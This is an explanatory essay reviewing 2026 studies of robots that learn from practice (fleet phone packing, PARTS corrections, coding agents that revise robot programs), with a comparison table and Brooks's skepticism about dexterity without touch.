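Amin and colleagues tested learning from practice on laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts per round with no human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and after the second the robots folded about 50% more items per hour than before practice. Boxes were harder. Each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with expert help. Output fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second. On the hardest laundry and on espresso, practice more than doubled output and roughly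 halved the failures.

In a stricter test, the robot had to fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so these attempts took at most about 67 hours of robot time, not counting the time people took to lay the shirt out again.

The robots do not improve while they work, though. The company collects a batch of attempts, retrains the model and then sends it back. It starts each retraining from the original general model instead of the latest version, because errors might otherwise build up from round to round. Amin and colleagues say they chose batches for convenience and see continuous updates as a promising next step.

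### A working day with 96 robots

A fleet of robots can practise much faster than one. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a run in which 96 two-armed robots packed phones into boxes from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for their operators' lunch. Each robot had to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone in the right places and close the lid, which took two to three minutes. Together they made 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours, which would have taken one robot 96 such days.

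All the robots shared one policy, which ran in the cloud and kept training there while they worked. They received new versions during the day. The success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in 120 trials on two robots that had not taken part in the practice.

The robots learned only from their own successful attempts, but the system used their failures to choose which parts of those attempts to emphasize. When a robot failed, the system took roughly the last three seconds before the failure and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the policy more often on what the successful robots had done in those moments. For example, if one robot kept jamming the charger against the edge of the box, the system would train the policy on more examples of robots getting the charger in.

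This selection was essential. In a smaller run with 16 robots, success was 79.2% before practice. It rose to 86.7% when the team trained on the selected attempts, but fell to 64.2% when they trained on successful attempts chosen at random. Practice with eight robots also made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling stools. Larger fleets did better, but they also had more data because each robot practised for the same time. The study can't show whether the number of robots or the amount of practice made the difference.

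Nobody supplied new demonstrations or corrections during this stage, but people still judged all 9,834 attempts and unpacked the boxes again, at a rate of about one every two and a half seconds across the fleet. The policy had also needed expert help to get started. Across five tasks, demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3%, human corrections raised it to 81.0%, and the robots' own practice raised it to 97.3%.

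The final policies did better than human operators on all five tasks, but this is a low human baseline because the operators were steering robots by remote control. The operators packed the phone correctly only 75% of the time, and people using their own hands would surely do much better.

The same study also tried Physical Intelligence's method, which reached 75.0% on phones, lower than the policy's score before practice. This isn't a fair test of the method, because the team ran only one round of it. Amin and colleagues' box-folding robots also got slower after one round, but improved after two.

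### Practising only the hard part

Fleets are expensive, and much of their practice repeats steps the robots can already do. A robot that usually fails at the last step of a long task has to repeat all the earlier steps to try again. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PARTS, a method that lets the robot practise only the steps where it fails.

The main policy stays frozen. For each difficult step, a small extra network learns to add a limited correction to the main policy's movements. In one task, the robot sorted ten LEGO bricks by colour. It had learned with larger bricks and often didn't close its gripper far enough. The correction could change only how far the gripper closed. A program counted an attempt as successful if the brick rose at least five centimetres and stayed in the gripper for a second. The robot then put the brick down and tried again.

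After 17 minutes of practice, the robot sorted 82% of the bricks within the time limit, up from 54%. In another task, a robot had to unplug a cable from one router and plug it into another. It could already unplug the cable, so it practised only the insertion. After 29 minutes, it completed the whole task in 19 of 20 trials, up from 10.

Putting two earbuds into a charging case was much harder. Su and colleagues report that the combined success rate for earbuds and LEGO rose from 32% to 61%, which works out to a rise from 10% to 40% for earbuds alone. That is an increase from two successes in 20 trials to eight, and some of it could be due to luck.

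Freezing the main policy seems to have been wise. A rival method that kept updating it cut success on the cable task from 50% to 20%, and the robot sometimes failed even to unplug the cable, which it had done reliably before. The rival method normally gets human corrections, which Su and colleagues withheld from every method, but the drop still shows that practice can easily damage a skill that already works.

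People did less here than in the other studies, but they still chose which steps to practise, defined success and gave a few demonstrations. AI coding agents then wrote the programs that start each attempt, judge it and reset the scene. For the earbuds, a person also had to pick up any that fell on the floor and check the programs' judgements, because an earbud in its slot looks much like one resting on top of the slot.

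### Practice that changes the program

Robots can also improve without training a model's weights. In *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote ordinary code to control two robot arms and revised it based on the results. One agent chose what to try next, while another wrote the program, ran it and looked for the causes of failures. The agents saved notes and working code for later tasks.

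Some of the repairs resemble those of a human engineer. When the robot kept closing its gripper above a towel, the agent compared its records and found that the program's figure for the table height was off by 25 to 35 millimetres. It changed the program to measure the table with a camera on the robot's wrist, and the robot caught the towel on the next recorded attempt. In a game of tic-tac-toe, the program rejected a correct move because the camera software had detected two touching rings as one, and the agent fixed that software without changing how the robot moved.

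The agents produced working programs for seven of eight tasks. This took from 1.5 hours for collecting blocks in a bowl to 45 hours for pushing a T-shaped object into position. They often kept improving after the first success. For example, the time needed to stack five blocks and take the tower apart again fell from 285 seconds to 156.

Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.1% on the eight tasks. This figure pools attempts from the whole period of development, including those with earlier versions of the programs, so it doesn't measure the reliability of the finished ones. On the eighth task, plugging in an Ethernet cable, the program failed all four tries by itself but succeeded in 10 of 17 when GPT-6 Astra, a language model, made decisions between the stages while the robot worked. The average must include these assisted attempts, because if the task had counted as zero,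 the other seven would have had to average 104%.

A second headline figure, 84.4% on 42 simulated tasks, does not match the paper's detailed results. It is supposed to be the average of five groups of tasks, but three scored 41%, 74% and 56%. Even with perfect scores on the other two, the average would be about 74%.

The finished programs are faster. The stacking program takes about three minutes per cycle and uses no language model. When a model wrote the code during the task, the same job took 13.7 minutes, including 10.6 minutes of model reasoning. A finished program can still react to camera input, but only in ways the agents wrote into it.

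People also helped occasionally. In one simulated task, the agent succeeded more often after someone suggested a vision model it had overlooked. In another case, with nobody available to help, the agent worked out that it could push hard-to-grasp disks somewhere more accessible. It later reused this technique in tic-tac-toe.

This kind of practice can also take place in a simulator. *RESET* (2026) describes a coding agent that works in a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings. In one attempt, the robot held an apple beside a bowl instead of putting it in. The agent replaced a single movement to one height with a series of progressively lower movements, and the next attempt worked. The final programs ran unchanged on real robots. Practicing in a simulator avoids thousands of physical resets, but only for tasks that the simulator can copy well.

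### Which robots learn in real time

The table lists the systems roughly from fastest to slowest. The success rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| System | Experience needed | Success before and after | Human help | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration of 3–12 seconds | 59% after | Demonstration | Only the context |
| PARTS, cable task | 29 minutes of practice | 50% to 95% | Setup and some resets | Small added networks, during practice |
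| GR00T 2 | Five demonstrations and 30 minutes of training | 40% to 95% | Demonstrations | Weights, before work starts |
| 96-robot fleet, phone packing | One working day (660 robot-hours) | 79.2% to 98.3% | Judging attempts and resets | Shared weights in the cloud, during practice |
| PyRUA-REAL, seven tasks | 1.5 to 45 hours to the first success | 92% to 100% over all attempts | Goals and occasional hints | Code, between attempts |
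| π\*0.6, strict T-shirt task | 1,200 attempts in two rounds | Often failed, then 97% | Judging attempts and resets | Weights, after each round |

PARTS comes closest to real-time learning because the robot tries something, finds out whether it worked, improves within the same half-hour and keeps the improvement. GEN-1.5 is much faster, but it copies a person instead of learning from its own mistakes, and it doesn't keep what it learned.

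The phone-packing fleet also counts as real-time learning, since its policy improved while the robots were still packing. Each robot contributed only about 1% of the experience, so the fleet learned collectively over a day rather than each robot learning by itself in a few minutes. PyRUA-REAL also learns during practice, but usually over many hours, and its programs don't change once they are finished. Physical Intelligence's robots learn between sessions and GR00T 2 learns before the job begins, so neither learns in real time.

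Even the systems that qualify learned in practice sessions. Somebody had defined success, and a person or a program judged every attempt and put the objects back. No robot in this section has learned from its own mishaps while doing a real job in a home, as Moravec imagined his kitchen robot would. The progress fits the explanations based on checkable answers and trials that are easy to repeat quite well, because a program can easily check whether a brick is in the gripper, and the robot can put the brick back by itself.

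### Brooks on touch and dexterity

Some roboticists doubt that more practice and more video will ever give robots skilful hands. Brooks (2025) argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the money investors are putting into training humanoids will not make the robots dexterous. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

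His main reason is that videos of people's hands don't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which let you feel a glass slipping before you can see it move. Brooks adds that deep learning succeeded with speech and pictures partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and prepare sound and images. They have no comparable tradition for touch, so he doubts that a large network can make up for the missing data.

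Robots have since done more without touch than this suggests. In the fleet study, robots pushed a charger into a power strip, unplugged a phone and put it in its place in 97.5% of trials, using only cameras and the positions of their joints. Su and colleagues' robot used the same kinds of information to plug in its cable. GR00T 2 also controlled a five-fingered hand that lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted it, succeeding in 65% of trials after seeing only a human demonstration.

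These results weaken the claim that precise work needs touch, but they don't show general dexterity. Each robot did one task well, and the plugs and sockets were always the same. The failures also fit Brooks's argument. The earbud robot had trouble partly because its gripper blocked the camera's view of the slot, and a person who couldn't see the slot would rely on touch.

Robot makers are also adding touch sensors. Figure's newest robot has them in its hands, along with cameras in its palms, and Figure says these let it pick out individual pills, which its earlier robots could not do. This is good evidence that robots can have a sense of touch, and it supports Brooks's view that they need one. The sensors don't solve the data problem, because the Index videos don't record touch. Wearable devices that do, such as Maniformer's, could help, although a glove's readings would still have to match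 those from the sensors in a robot's hand.

Brooks predicts that there will be plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, but that they will look like neither people nor today's humanoid robots. He also thinks that two-legged robots are not yet safe for people to stand near while the robots walk, which would matter in a home even if their hands were perfect.
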